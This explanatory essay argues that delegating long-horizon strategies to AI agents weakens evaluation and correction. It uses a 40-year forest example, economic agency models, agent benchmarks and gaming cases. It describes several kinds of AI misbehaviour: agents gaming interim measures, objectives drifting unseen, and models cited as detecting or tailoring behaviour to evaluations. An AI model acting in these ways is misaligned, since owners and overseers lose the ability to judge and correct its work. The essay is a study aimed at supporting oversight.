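# Why delegating long-term strategies to AI agents makes them harder to evaluate and correct

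## What long-horizon delegation is, and the argument against it

Long-horizon delegation means giving someone else a task whose value becomes clear only long after the work is done. Pension funds do it when they hire investment managers, and landowners do it when they pay a forester to grow trees that their grandchildren will cut down. People can now also delegate such tasks to AI systems, which can plan and act over many steps without new instructions at each one. The argument for caution is that a longer wait for results makes it harder to judge whether the work serves the person who asked for it, and harder to correct the problem if it doesn't.

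In economics, the principal is the person or organisation that delegates a task, and the agent is whoever carries it out. Here the agent is usually an AI system that acts on its own over many steps. The task should serve the principal's aims, but an agent with different motives may put its own first and withhold information. Economists have studied this principal–agent problem extensively in human organisations, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by three Google DeepMind researchers, applies it to AI. The researchers doubt that most current AI agents have a hidden agenda. Problems can arise without one, because a designer may write down an incomplete objective or the system may exploit a loophole in the score used to train it.

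### A forest planted today

The running example is a landowner who delegates the management of a bare hillside to an AI agent. The agent chooses the species, orders the seedlings, hires the planting crews, decides when to thin the stand and reports to the owner every year. The owner wants the most valuable timber the hillside can produce by the harvest in 40 years, and soil still fit for a second planting. No AI model is likely to stay in service that long, so "the agent" here means the whole system of model, instructions, stored notes and tools, parts of which will need replacing along the way.

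Whether the owner should plant depends on patience, the willingness to give up a smaller gain now for a larger one later. Economists measure it by the discount rate *r*, the yearly percentage by which a person marks down future gains, which is lower for more patient people. A sum *X* that arrives in *t* years is worth *X*/(1 + *r*)^*t* today. Suppose that planting a hectare costs $1,000 and that its timber will sell for $10,000 in year 40 (both figures are invented). An owner with a discount rate of 3% values the harvest at about $3,070 today and plants, while an owner with a rate of 7% values it at about $670 and does not. Planting is worthwhile only at rates below roughly 5.9%.

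Machine learning expresses the discount rate as a discount factor, γ, which is at least 0 and below 1. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, give the standard form, in which γ multiplies a reward once for every step of delay and so sets the trade-off between immediate and future rewards. With one step per year, γ equals 1/(1 + *r*), so the patient owner's 3% becomes a γ of about 0.97. The formula mainly applies to agents trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. An agent that works from written instructions may have no such number for the owner to inspect or set.

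The forest is a patient strategy because it costs more than it returns for a long time and pays off at the end. The patience premium is the extra return it earns over the best impatient alternative.

### Three lengths that "long" can mean

People use "long-horizon" for at least three quantities. Human working time is the number of hours a skilled person would need for the task. Run length is how long an agent works without a person checking it. Payoff delay is the time from an action until anyone can observe its real worth.

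The time an agent spends on a task can be very different from the time it takes to find out whether the work was good. Choosing seedlings might take a forester an hour and an agent a few minutes, but if the seed came from the wrong climate, the owner may find out ten years later, in the first severe drought. An agent might also spend a week without supervision on a mathematical proof, which a proof-checking program then accepts or rejects as soon as the run ends.

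The best-known figures on AI agents are the "time horizons" published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly distinguishes this from how long an agent runs, and agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. METR also doesn't count a series of small jobs as one long task, so it treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

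Researchers who build agents often define "horizon" in another way. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires. Payoff delay is not among the eleven task characteristics that Tomašev and colleagues list, but three of them are related to it: duration (how long the task takes to carry out), verifiability (how hard and costly it is to validate the outcome) and reversibility (how far anyone can undo the effects). The seedling order takes little time to carry out, but its outcome is hard to validate and its effects are hard to undo, and both problems get worse as the trees grow.

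### Evaluating an agent and correcting it

Evaluating an agent means finding out whether it serves the principal, and correcting it means changing what happens. A forest owner who delegates to an agent may be able to do one without the other. For example, a soil scientist might prove in year 15 that the agent chose the wrong species, but the owner would still have 15-year-old trees of that species. Or the owner might be free to dismiss the agent at any time but have no evidence for deciding whether to do so.

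Correction has more than one part. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) calls the principal's revocable authorisation a mandate, and distinguishes revoking it from shutting the agent down. An agent that has lost its mandate is no longer authorised to act on the principal's behalf but may still be running, whereas an agent that has been shut down does nothing. The customer may hold the power to revoke the mandate while the vendor holds the power to shut the agent down. Either one stops further actions, but neither undoes what the agent has already done, such as planting trees.

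### The argument in four premises

The case against delegating patient strategies to AI agents runs as follows.

1. Evidence about a patient strategy's worth arrives late.
2. Principals therefore rely on interim measures, meaning anything they can observe before the payoff, and an agent can raise such a measure without raising the final payoff (gaming).
3. Meanwhile the goal that the agent's actions serve can change without showing (objective drift).
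4. Faults that the principal finds late are costly to correct.

Conclusion: part of the patience premium can serve ends that the principal did not choose, and the principal may not see it happen.

For the first decade, the hillside's owner might have little to judge the agent by except survival counts and tree heights. A fast-growing species planted in dense rows does well on both but may make poor timber. In year 12, somebody might install a newer model that puts more weight on keeping yearly costs down. The agent would then fall behind on thinning, and the crowded stems would stay slender while the annual accounts looked better than before. In year 25, a timber buyer might inspect the stand and offer half of what the owner expected. Dismissing the agent at that point would not recover the 13 years of growth.

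The conclusion is about what can happen, and it does not need all four premises. Late evidence and gameable measures are enough if the agent's objective was wrong from the start. Objective drift extends the worry to an agent that passed every test at the start. The losses from correcting a strategy late explain why the owner is still worse off after discovering the problem. The argument also claims that the same agent, with the same flaws, would be easier to judge and correct on a task that produced results within a week. Agents also fail at short tasks, and human foresters face the same temptations, but neither fact refutes this comparison.

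A better reply challenges the "therefore" in premise 2. Even if evidence about a strategy's *worth* arrives late, there can be plenty of early evidence about the agent's *conduct*. The owner can read the agent's records, send an inspector up the hill and compare the planting with the plan. If the owner can learn enough from the agent's conduct, a 40-year wait for the timber price matters much less. Much of the dispute is about how much the owner can learn this way.

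The numbered argument is a reconstruction that joins claims different authors make separately, mostly about tasks far shorter than the one in the forest example. Chen and colleagues observe that outcome-only signals, such as a single pass-or-fail check at the end, become uninformative as the number of steps grows. This supports the premise about late evidence only by analogy, because it concerns steps rather than years. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a remark from MIT Technology Review that is closer to the premise. It says that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Slow confirmation therefore makes an agent harder to train as well as harder to judge.

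Chen and colleagues report that when outcomes are uninformative, developers create denser, step-by-step interim measures to train and evaluate agents. They warn that if both sets of measures rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress, an error in those assumptions biases both training and evaluation. An owner who uses tree height both to reward the agent and to audit it runs this risk.

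The evidence so far for the premise about changing objectives comes from short runs and laboratory settings. Chen and colleagues list quiet drift from the assigned goal as one way agents fail on tasks lasting several hours. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which language models detected that they were being evaluated, or tailored their behaviour to the evaluation. Those experiments are more relevant to whether a change in objectives would show than to whether one occurs.

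Tomašev and colleagues come closest to describing the harm of late correction when they argue that irreversible actions call for stricter limits on liability and authority than reversible ones. Qi and colleagues add that a minor error early in a chain of actions can lead to serious ones, and that human oversight of agents is increasingly intermittent. The reconstruction adds the link to patience, which is that the same waiting that makes the strategy profitable also weakens the owner's control.

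### How long agents work unattended today

METR's series began with *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), in which Kwa, West and colleagues timed human experts on a set of mostly software tasks and then ran AI agents on the same tasks. They fit a curve for each model that predicts its chance of success from how long a task takes humans. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. In January METR (2026) put the horizon at about 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4 of 2023 and at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes, and found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March changed the measurements somewhat. Evidence on the longest tasks was already limited, since METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Lee (2026),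 in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. By May METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Citing The Information's account of the figures, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models did much worse on the update's tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom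 America.

Figures from inside the AI companies are lower. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of agents. He finds 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI number includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. By his account, METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was 4 hours. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and an expert who knows the work may be up to ten times faster. Naam attributes the rest to the messiness of real work.

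All these numbers are human working times, so how long an agent runs has to be inferred. If agents work several times faster than people, a task that takes a person a 40-hour week might take an agent a day or less. Tomašev and colleagues describe a range of delegated tasks, the longest of which span "days or weeks". It is therefore fair to say that agent runs last from hours to weeks, while the forest takes about 2,000 weeks.

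Extrapolating the trend in time horizons is not a reliable guide to when AI agents could handle long-term strategies. Eleven more doublings at 3.6 months each would take the horizon from one working week to a 40-year career in a little over three years, but equal multiples of time are not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps. A more basic problem for delegation is the kind of task measured. Until the November update, METR chose tasks that a program could score automatically, a restriction that Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, puts first among the differences between those tasks and real ones. The payoff delay of these tasks was close to zero, and further doublings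 in human working time would not lengthen it.

The claims about delays of years are thus partly extrapolation, though some premises depend on it more than others. If an agent orders the wrong seedlings today, the evidence will come late and the remedy will be expensive, whatever happens to AI in the meantime. Those two premises follow from how trees grow. The premise about changing objectives depends more on extrapolation, because agents built on language models are only a few years old and nobody has yet watched one hold a mandate for a decade. A 40-year mandate would probably consist of many thousands of short runs, with stored notes, new models and occasional human reviews in between. Today's experiments can give the owner some information about each run, but much less about what passes from one to the next.

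## Why an agent's conduct is hard to judge before the payoff

The owner of the hillside can know a lot about what the agent does. The agent's records might show that in its first spring it bought 2,500 seedlings per hectare from a nursery two valleys away, hired a crew to plant them two metres apart, and came in 4% under budget. An inspector could confirm all of this in an afternoon, but not whether the planting was wise, because that depends on droughts, beetles and timber prices decades from now.

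An owner can judge an agent by its conduct instead of its results only if the owner already knows what good conduct looks like. A forest owner can check records to catch an agent that bills for seedlings it never planted. The records are much less useful if the owner does not know which species suits the hillside, and people often delegate a job because they cannot answer such questions themselves. Economists have mostly studied the reverse situation, in which the principal knows what the agent should do but cannot see whether the agent does it. The owner of a forest run by a well-documented AI agent may see every step but not know which steps are right. In both situations, the principal has to infer what they do not know from what they can observe, and the same arithmetic determines how quickly they can do so.

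### How many signals it takes

The agent's strategy is sound if it gives the owner a good chance of valuable timber and healthy soil, and unsound otherwise. A signal is anything the owner observes that might help distinguish the two. How informative it is depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing it under a sound strategy divided by the probability of seeing it under an unsound one. By Bayes' rule, the owner multiplies the prior odds that the strategy is sound by this ratio to get the odds after seeing the signal. A signal that is equally likely under both kinds of strategy has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

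Suppose a strategy is sound, but the owner starts at even odds that it is and wants to be 95% confident, which means odds of 19 to 1. Once a year a forester reports whether the trees grew faster than the regional average. They do so in 55% of years under a sound strategy and in 50% under an unsound one (all figures here are invented). A good year multiplies the odds by 0.55/0.50, or 1.1, and a bad year multiplies them by 0.45/0.50, or 0.9.

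Because the ratios multiply, it is easier to add their logarithms. A good year adds 0.0953 and a bad year subtracts 0.1054. If the strategy is sound, the average gain per year is 0.55 × 0.0953 − 0.45 × 0.1054, or about 0.005. The owner needs a total of ln 19, or 2.94, which takes about 590 signals on average, or 590 years at one signal a year. Over the forest's 40 years, a sound strategy would typically produce 22 good years and 18 bad ones, which would raise the owner's confidence from 50% to 55%.

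The owner needs far fewer signals when each one is sharper. If good years come 90% of the time under a sound strategy and 50% under an unsound one, each signal adds 0.368 on average and about 8 are enough. At 70% against 50%, the owner would need about 36, which just fits within the life of the stand. For weak signals, doubling the gap between the two probabilities cuts the number needed to roughly a quarter, so an owner spending money on monitoring should usually buy a better measurement before buying more of the same one.

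Even the harvest is only one signal. Suppose the sale price beats the owner's target 90% of the time after a sound strategy and 50% of the time after an unsound one, since a good market can also raise the price. If the owner starts out 50% confident that the strategy was sound, one good sale raises that to 64%. Eight harvests would raise it to about 95%, but they would take 320 years on a single hillside.

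Parallel cases can help. An owner with 590 hillsides under the same strategy could collect 590 weak signals in one year, but they usually aren't independent. A dry summer slows growth across the whole region, and if the results on any two hillsides have a correlation of just 0.1, all 590 carry about as much information as 10 independent ones. Parallel planting also doesn't shorten the wait, since hillsides planted this spring will all be harvested in 40 years. An agent that approves thousands of two-year loans is much easier to judge because its employer will soon have many final outcomes, although a recession can make the loans fail together.

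### What waiting buys and what it costs

If early signals are weak, the owner can wait for better ones before judging and paying the agent. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2019), in *Only Time Will Tell*, work out how long this wait should be. They are thinking of fund managers, credit raters and chief executives, whose decisions can take years to turn out well or badly.

In one model, the agent acts once, at the start, choosing between a careful action and a careless one that takes less effort. The principal cannot see this choice and observes only the signals that arrive over time, such as yearly output, loan defaults or performance reviews. Before the agent acts, the principal commits to a schedule of payments that depend on those signals. The payments cannot be negative, so the principal can withhold a bonus but cannot impose a fine. The principal looks for the cheapest schedule that still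 gives the agent enough incentive to choose the careful action.

Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp measure the evidence by rewriting the likelihood ratio as 1 − *p*L/*p*H, where *p*H is the probability of the whole record so far under the careful action and *p*L is its probability under the careless one. The measure is 0 when the record is equally likely under both actions and 1 when a careless agent could not have produced it. If neither side minds risk, the principal should pay a bonus only for the most convincing record possible by the payment date. The informativeness at time *t*, *I*(*t*), is the value of the measure for the most convincing record possible by then. It can rise over time but never fall, because the principal can always ignore extra signals.

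Early evidence can point the wrong way even when there is more evidence in total. In one of the paper's examples, a careless agent succeeds in half of all periods, while a careful agent's chance of success in period *t* is 1 − *ρ*^*t*. With *ρ* at 2/3, the careful agent succeeds only a third of the time in the first period, but 56% of the time in the second and 80% in the fourth. The record that most strongly suggests an agent is careful therefore begins with a failure. Similarly, Casamatta and Pouget (2015), in *Fund managers' contracts and financial markets' short-termism*, cite a mandate for Australia's sovereign wealth fund under which returns are expected to be below the benchmark while the board is still building up its long-term holdings. In such a setting, an overseer who dismisses agents after a poor first year would dismiss the better ones more often.

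In the hillside example, the model's signal is a serious dieback, which strikes a carefully planted stand at a rate of 2% a year and a carelessly planted one at 7% (these rates are also invented). The most convincing record is then an unbroken run of healthy years. Its informativeness after *t* years is 1 − e^(−0.05*t*), where 0.05 is the gap between the two rates. This reaches 0.5 after about 14 years and 0.83 after about 36.

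Better evidence allows a smaller bonus. If the owner pays in year 14, a careless agent would collect the bonus half as often as a careful one, so the bonus has to be worth twice what the agent saves by cutting corners. By year 36, a careless agent would collect it only a sixth as often, so 1.2 times the saving is enough. But in the model the agent discounts the future more heavily than the owner does, so with every year of delay the owner has to promise a larger sum to keep the bonus equally attractive. The best time to pay is when the growth rate of the evidence's informativeness has fallen to the difference between the two discount rates.

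| Agent's discount rate minus the owner's | Best year to pay the bonus | Owner's cost, as a multiple of what the agent saves by cutting corners |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 14 | 4.0 |
| 1 percentage point | 36 | 1.7 |
| None | 40 (the harvest) | 1.2 |

The table assumes that the agent has no attractive offers elsewhere. If it does, the owner must offer a larger package anyway and can pay sooner. Companies appear to wait longer to pay executives when evidence of performance arrives slowly. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp cite Gopalan and colleagues, who found that firms with more growth opportunities and higher research spending spread executive pay over a longer period.

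### Would a patient agent solve the problem?

These numbers complicate the case against delegating long-term strategies to AI. Much of what the owner pays in the first row of the table comes from the agent's impatience. Human agents have good reasons to be impatient, because they have rent to pay and may not live to see the payoff, but an AI agent has no such reasons. If somebody could build one that discounts the future no more than the owner does, the cost of giving it the right incentives would fall from 4 times the saving to 1.2 times. Long tasks would then be the ones where an AI agent is easier to hold to account than a person.

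This is correct within the model, but it applies to a real hillside only if the agent values the deferred reward, the evidence eventually arrives, and the owner can tolerate whatever the agent does in the meantime.

A deferred bonus may not influence an agent, even one trained with a discount factor close to 1, which gives weight to later steps. That weight applies to the score used in training, and a payment into an account in year 36 may have no connection with that score. The agent may also have been replaced by the time the bonus is paid. If the bonus goes to the tenth successor of the model that chose the seedlings, the original model has no incentive to be careful unless it values its successors' rewards.

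The owner could promise the deferred fee to the company that supplies the agent. A company does value money, and it might still exist in 36 years, but it also has shareholders. Shleifer and Vishny (1990), in *Equilibrium Short Horizons of Investors and Firms*, argue that shareholders push companies towards short horizons even when everybody involved is rational. Their argument is based on arbitrage, which means buying assets for less than they are worth and waiting for the price to correct. Waiting ties up capital, so arbitrage is cheaper in assets that cannot stay mispriced for long. Competition evens out the net return on all such trades, so the slow trades, which cost more, have to offer a bigger discount. As a result, assets whose value takes years to show are priced further below their true worth.

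Suppose capital costs arbitrageurs five percentage points a year more than an asset earns. They would pay up to about $95 for something worth $100 if its price will correct within a year, but only about $61 if the correction takes ten years. Shleifer and Vishny argue that company managers avoid even good projects that would leave their shares severely underpriced, because underpricing can get them fired or invite a takeover. A supplier whose fee depends on a harvest in year 36 would have this kind of slow-to-correct asset on its books.

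The argument assumes, as Casamatta and Pouget point out, that long-run arbitrage costs more to begin with. It also requires that investors lack information, since short horizons do harm when outsiders cannot tell a good long-term project from a bad one. Froot, Perold and Stein (1991), in *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons*, describe a benchmark in which share prices reflect everything that managers know. Announcing a valuable project then raises the price at once, however late the project pays off, so investors who plan to sell next month have no reason to object.

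Some evidence supports this emphasis on information. *The Horizon of Investors' Information and Corporate Investment* (Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard, 2023) used the text of firms' regulatory filings to estimate how long their projects take to pay off. It found that firms with long-term projects invested more when investors' long-term information improved. But investors also choose what to learn about. *Executive Compensation and Short-Termism* (Piccolo, 2018) presents a model in which investors who expect a firm to pursue early results study those results, which gives the firm more reason to pursue them, so both can stay focused on the short term. Like the forest owner, the supplier's shareholders in year 5 would know that the trees were alive, but little else about whether the company would ever earn its fee.

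Weak evidence can also distort the choice of task before anyone hires an agent. Casamatta and Pouget describe a model by Gümbel in which investors want to find out how able a fund manager is. In the model, trading on short-term information is less efficient but gives a more precise signal of the manager's ability, so investors end up favouring it. By the same logic, a landowner might plant poplars, which are ready to cut much sooner, instead of better timber that takes 40 years, just to learn earlier whether the agent is any good. The owner would then lose the patience premium even if the agent were perfectly trustworthy.

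In Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp's model, the remedy also requires a signal that eventually separates careful from careless conduct. If dieback struck carefully and carelessly managed stands at the same rate, waiting would not make the evidence more informative. The owner's request for soil still fit for a second planting raises a similar problem, because the real test is how that planting grows, years after the harvest and the last payment. The model also assumes that the principal can commit to the payments at the start, whereas a bonus due in year 36 may depend on the owner's heirs.

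Even if the bonus works exactly as intended, it affects only the agent's motives. In the model, the agent knows which action is the careful one and needs a reason to take it. An agent that sincerely believes in the wrong seed will plant it, miss the bonus and leave the owner with the trees that grow from it. Deferred pay also offers little protection against an incomplete objective, because an agent that pursues one faithfully may expect to be rewarded. Foster and Young showed, in work on how agents game their results, that deferred pay also doesn't screen out fund managers who fake skill with risky bets.

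The forest agent's work is also harder to judge because it acts every year, while the agent in the model acts once. Thinning the stand in year 20 starts a new wait for results, and by the time they are clear, they will be mixed with the effects of hundreds of later decisions. The bonus doesn't correct any of these decisions along the way. An owner who wants to step in earlier needs ways to judge the work before the outcome is known, and whether present-day checks can do that is partly an empirical question.

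### What present tests miss in software

Software developers face the forest owner's problem over a shorter time, because later changes to a program build on earlier ones. A change can pass all of today's tests and still make next month's work harder. Programmers call this technical debt. Two teams measured it in 2026, and their results at first seem to disagree.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new requirement and must extend its earlier code. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for exact text. The tool must later handle JavaScript and C++, then match patterns in the structure of the code, then apply automatic fixes, then handle three more languages. An agent that ties everything to Python at the first checkpoint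 will have much to rewrite. The agent never sees the tests, and the instructions describe only how the program must behave, so the agent chooses the internal design.

None of the 15 agents solved a single problem from beginning to end, and the best, which ran on GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. Orlanski and colleagues also measured erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already very complex, and verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run by Claude Opus 4.7, the program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, largely because the agent pasted in nearly the same block of code for each of seven options.

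Compared with 473 human-run Python projects, the agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose. It also got worse several times faster per step, but that comparison favors the humans because an agent's checkpoint adds a whole feature, while a human commit may change one line. Instructions to write clean code lowered erosion and verbosity from the start, but in most cases the code still deteriorated at about the same rate.

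On this evidence, code that passes its tests still seems to become harder to maintain. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, using a benchmark called SWE-Maintain. They took 100 sequences of three real changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. For the second and third change in each sequence, the agent attempted the same task twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from the code it had produced itself in the earlier steps. The task, agent and tests were the same in both attempts, so the average difference in success reflects the inherited code. Five coding systems, each run with two underlying models, produced 1,996 such pairs in total.

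Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the new tasks when they started from their own code (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). At the first step, where both attempts start from identical code, the own-code attempts did 1.8 points better, so random variation between runs does not explain the loss. When Pan and colleagues also required all tests from earlier steps to still pass, success dropped from 33.6% to 19.6%.

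Pan and colleagues then looked for the source of the loss. In 68% of cases, the agent's own starting code already failed tests from earlier steps, and only 1.9% of those cases ended with every test passing. Where the inherited code passed all the earlier tests and didn't already solve the next task, agents scored 2.7 points higher when they started from their own code than from the developers'. The interval runs from −0.5 to +6.1, so there may be no difference, but a disadvantage of more than half a point is unlikely. They conclude that the debt consists mainly of faults that agents leave unrepaired, and that agents' code is otherwise no harder to build on.

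This weakens the argument about delegation. Tests already existed for the faults behind most of the 14 points, but the researchers had hidden those tests from the agents. An owner who reran every old test after every change would have caught most of these faults straight away. In software, then, a good archive of tests can catch much of what a test of the newest change misses.

SlopCodeBench conflicts with this finding less than it seems to. Orlanski and colleagues measured properties of the code, whereas Pan and colleagues measured what happened to the next agent that used it. An appendix to SlopCodeBench reports that the correlation between erosion and the next checkpoint's pass rate is −0.018, practically zero, while the correlation with the next checkpoint's cost is 0.167, weak but positive. So in both studies ugly code barely predicts failure at the next step. SlopCodeBench suggests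 that such code may take agents more effort to work with, and the average cost per checkpoint grew 2.2-fold between the start and the end of a problem. But the programs were also growing and the tasks changing, and the study had no parallel run from cleaner code for comparison. SWE-Maintain did have one, and on tasks that agents solved from both starting points, they used only about 3% more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) when they worked from their own code.

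The reassuring result in SWE-Maintain, however, comes from only 619 of the 1,996 pairs, those in which the agent had done well so far, and these tended to involve easier tasks. The sequences were only three steps long, and the developers' own version of a typical change touched 17 lines. The gap between the two starting points widened from 4.0 points at the second step to 7.2 at the third, which suggests that it might grow further in longer sequences. But that growth includes inherited failures, so it doesn't show that code which passes its tests gets worse with age, and neither study ran long enough to test whether it does.

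In one case from SWE-Maintain, a fault stayed hidden while every test passed. An agent had to make the scheduling library parse_crontab work with a newer version of Python. The human developer had defined the necessary names once for the whole file, while the agent repaired only the lines that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Then the project gained new code that relied on the file-wide names. When the agent's third task was to accept "sun" as the last day of a range of weekdays, 8 of the 10 tests failed, in code unrelated to Sundays. The new code had assumed the developer's solution, so a team working with the agent's version all along might have noticed the fault sooner. Rerunning the old tests would not have helped, because none of them covered the later code's need for the file-wide names.

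## How interim measures can be gamed

An interim measure such as tree height may be a poor guide to the timber's final value. It can also start as a good guide and stop being one because the owner judges the agent by it. The agent then games the measure, even without any wish to deceive, by favouring whatever raises it.

When choosing a measure, the owner can check records from older forests to see whether tall young trees usually become valuable ones, and so rule out a measure that never worked. These records are less useful against gaming, because the people who managed those forests may have had no reason to grow tall trees just to improve a report.

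### A measure that failed without gaming

Heart-attack survivors who have extra heartbeats run a higher risk of sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress these beats also prevent deaths. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, and only these patients entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. Everyone in the main trial had already done well on the interim measure, the suppression of extra beats.

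Over an average of 10 months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated, and the researchers stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on a placebo. The extra beats were a real warning sign, but suppressing them with these drugs made patients more likely to die, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

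Nobody gamed the measure in the trial, since the researchers wanted fewer deaths and counted them. However, *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* sets out Holman's view that the drug industry's financial interests make the case an instance of massive sponsorship bias. If he is right, some of the people who promoted the measure before the trial had a stake in it.

CAST exposed the error quickly because the deaths came within months and about half the patients took a placebo. If a fertiliser made trees taller but weakened their wood, the owner of a single hillside with no untreated plot might not find out for 40 years.

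### Borrowing from later years

An agent can improve this year's results by making later ones worse. For example, the forest agent might stop clearing the drainage ditches. The saving appears in the accounts at once, but the soil becomes waterlogged over the next decade, and repairing it costs more than clearing the ditches would have.

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) models company managers who face this temptation. A firm's natural earnings each year consist of a lasting part, which changes gradually, and temporary noise. Managers can add *b* to this year's earnings by giving up *c*(*b*) next year. The first dollar they borrow costs 1 + *r* dollars next year, where *r* is the discount rate on the firm's shares, so it doesn't reduce the firm's value. Each further dollar costs more, because managers sacrifice the least profitable investments first and then better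 ones, so the firm is worth most when they borrow nothing.

Investors see the reported earnings but not *b*. They use the latest earnings to forecast all future ones and give them a weight α₀, which lies between 0 and 1. An extra dollar of earnings this year therefore raises the share price by α₀/*r*. The managers plan to sell a fraction π of their shares at that price and keep the rest. They stop borrowing when the gain from one more dollar equals their part of next year's cost:

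1 + πα₀/*r* = (1 − π)*c*′(*b*)/(1 + *r*)

Here *c*′(*b*) is what the last borrowed dollar costs the firm next year. If the managers planned to sell no shares, π would be zero and they would borrow nothing. As an invented example, suppose *r* is 5%, the managers sell 10% of their shares, and α₀ is 0.5, its value when lasting changes in earnings have half the variance of the noise. One more dollar of earnings is then worth $2 to the managers, and they keep borrowing until the last borrowed dollar costs the firm $2.33 next year, compared with the $1.05 at which the firm would break even.

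Investors know that managers inflate earnings, work out by how much, and subtract that amount from what the firm reports. The managers inflate anyway, because investors would subtract the same amount from an honest report and conclude that the firm was doing badly. Stein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if managers could commit to honesty. Similarly, the forest's owner could know exactly how much the agent inflates the accounts and still end up with waterlogged soil.

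The model also complicates the advice to use more informative measures, because a principal will rely on them more, which makes distorting them more rewarding. If earnings were mostly noise and α₀ were only 0.1, the managers would stop borrowing once the last dollar borrowed cost $1.40 instead of $2.33. Stein suggests that young companies face less of this pressure because their current earnings reveal little about a product they have yet to develop. A more informative measure is still worth having if the agent cannot easily distort it.

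Borrowing also depends on concealment. Managers in the model would cut things that look like ordinary running costs, such as extra attention to clients that builds loyalty over several years. They would not cancel a new factory, because investors would notice. Stein concludes that accounting data will often fail to reveal this behaviour. He also rejects the popular argument that, because share prices tend to rise when firms announce new investment, managers are not behaving this way. In the example above, managers would reject any hidden investment that returned less than 133% within a year, so finding an acceptable project would be very good news.

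Some apparent borrowing from future results may be harmless or even informative. In *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior*, Aghamolla, Fang and Fu (2022) combine Stein's model with signalling theory to ask whether firms that cut research spending to meet an earnings target might be conveying private information about their prospects. Likewise, an owner who saw that the agent had skipped a year's ditch clearing would need to know why before calling it gaming.

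### Hiding rare losses

An agent can also raise its results by accepting a small chance of disaster. Consider an unskilled fund manager who makes a bet every year with a 10% chance of losing everything. If the bet is fair, it returns 11.1% in each good year, since 1/0.9 is 1.111. The manager has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of being able to show investors five straight years of 11.1% returns, although the average gain from the bets is zero.

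A skilled manager who really earned 11.1% every year would be certain to have the same record. The likelihood ratio of five clean years is therefore 1/0.59, or 1.7, which raises an investor's confidence that the manager is skilled from 50% to 63%. Reaching 95% would take 28 clean years.

Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, proved that an unskilled manager can imitate any such record. Suppose a skilled manager multiplies a fund by *x*₁ in the first year, *x*₂ in the second and so on, relative to a benchmark such as government bonds, with every factor at least 1. In year *t* the imitator makes a bet that multiplies the fund by *x*ₜ with probability at least 1/*x*ₜ and otherwise wipes it out. The probability of reproducing the entire record is at least 1 divided by the product of all the yearly factors. The imitator doesn't need to know how the skilled manager earns these returns,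 and suitable bets are available wherever people trade options.

The second part of the theorem is that an imitator can expect to take at least as large a share of the fund's expected returns in fees as a skilled manager does, under any contract that never makes managers hand money back. The risk of losing the bet lowers the imitator's expected fee and expected returns by the same proportion, so the share doesn't fall. In Foster and Young's example, a $100 million fund could safely earn 5% a year, and a skilled manager adds another 10% a year. The contract pays an annual fee of 2% of the fund plus 20% of the gains above the safe rate. Over ten years the skilled manager earns more than $80 million, and the imitator can expect somewhat more than $40 million.

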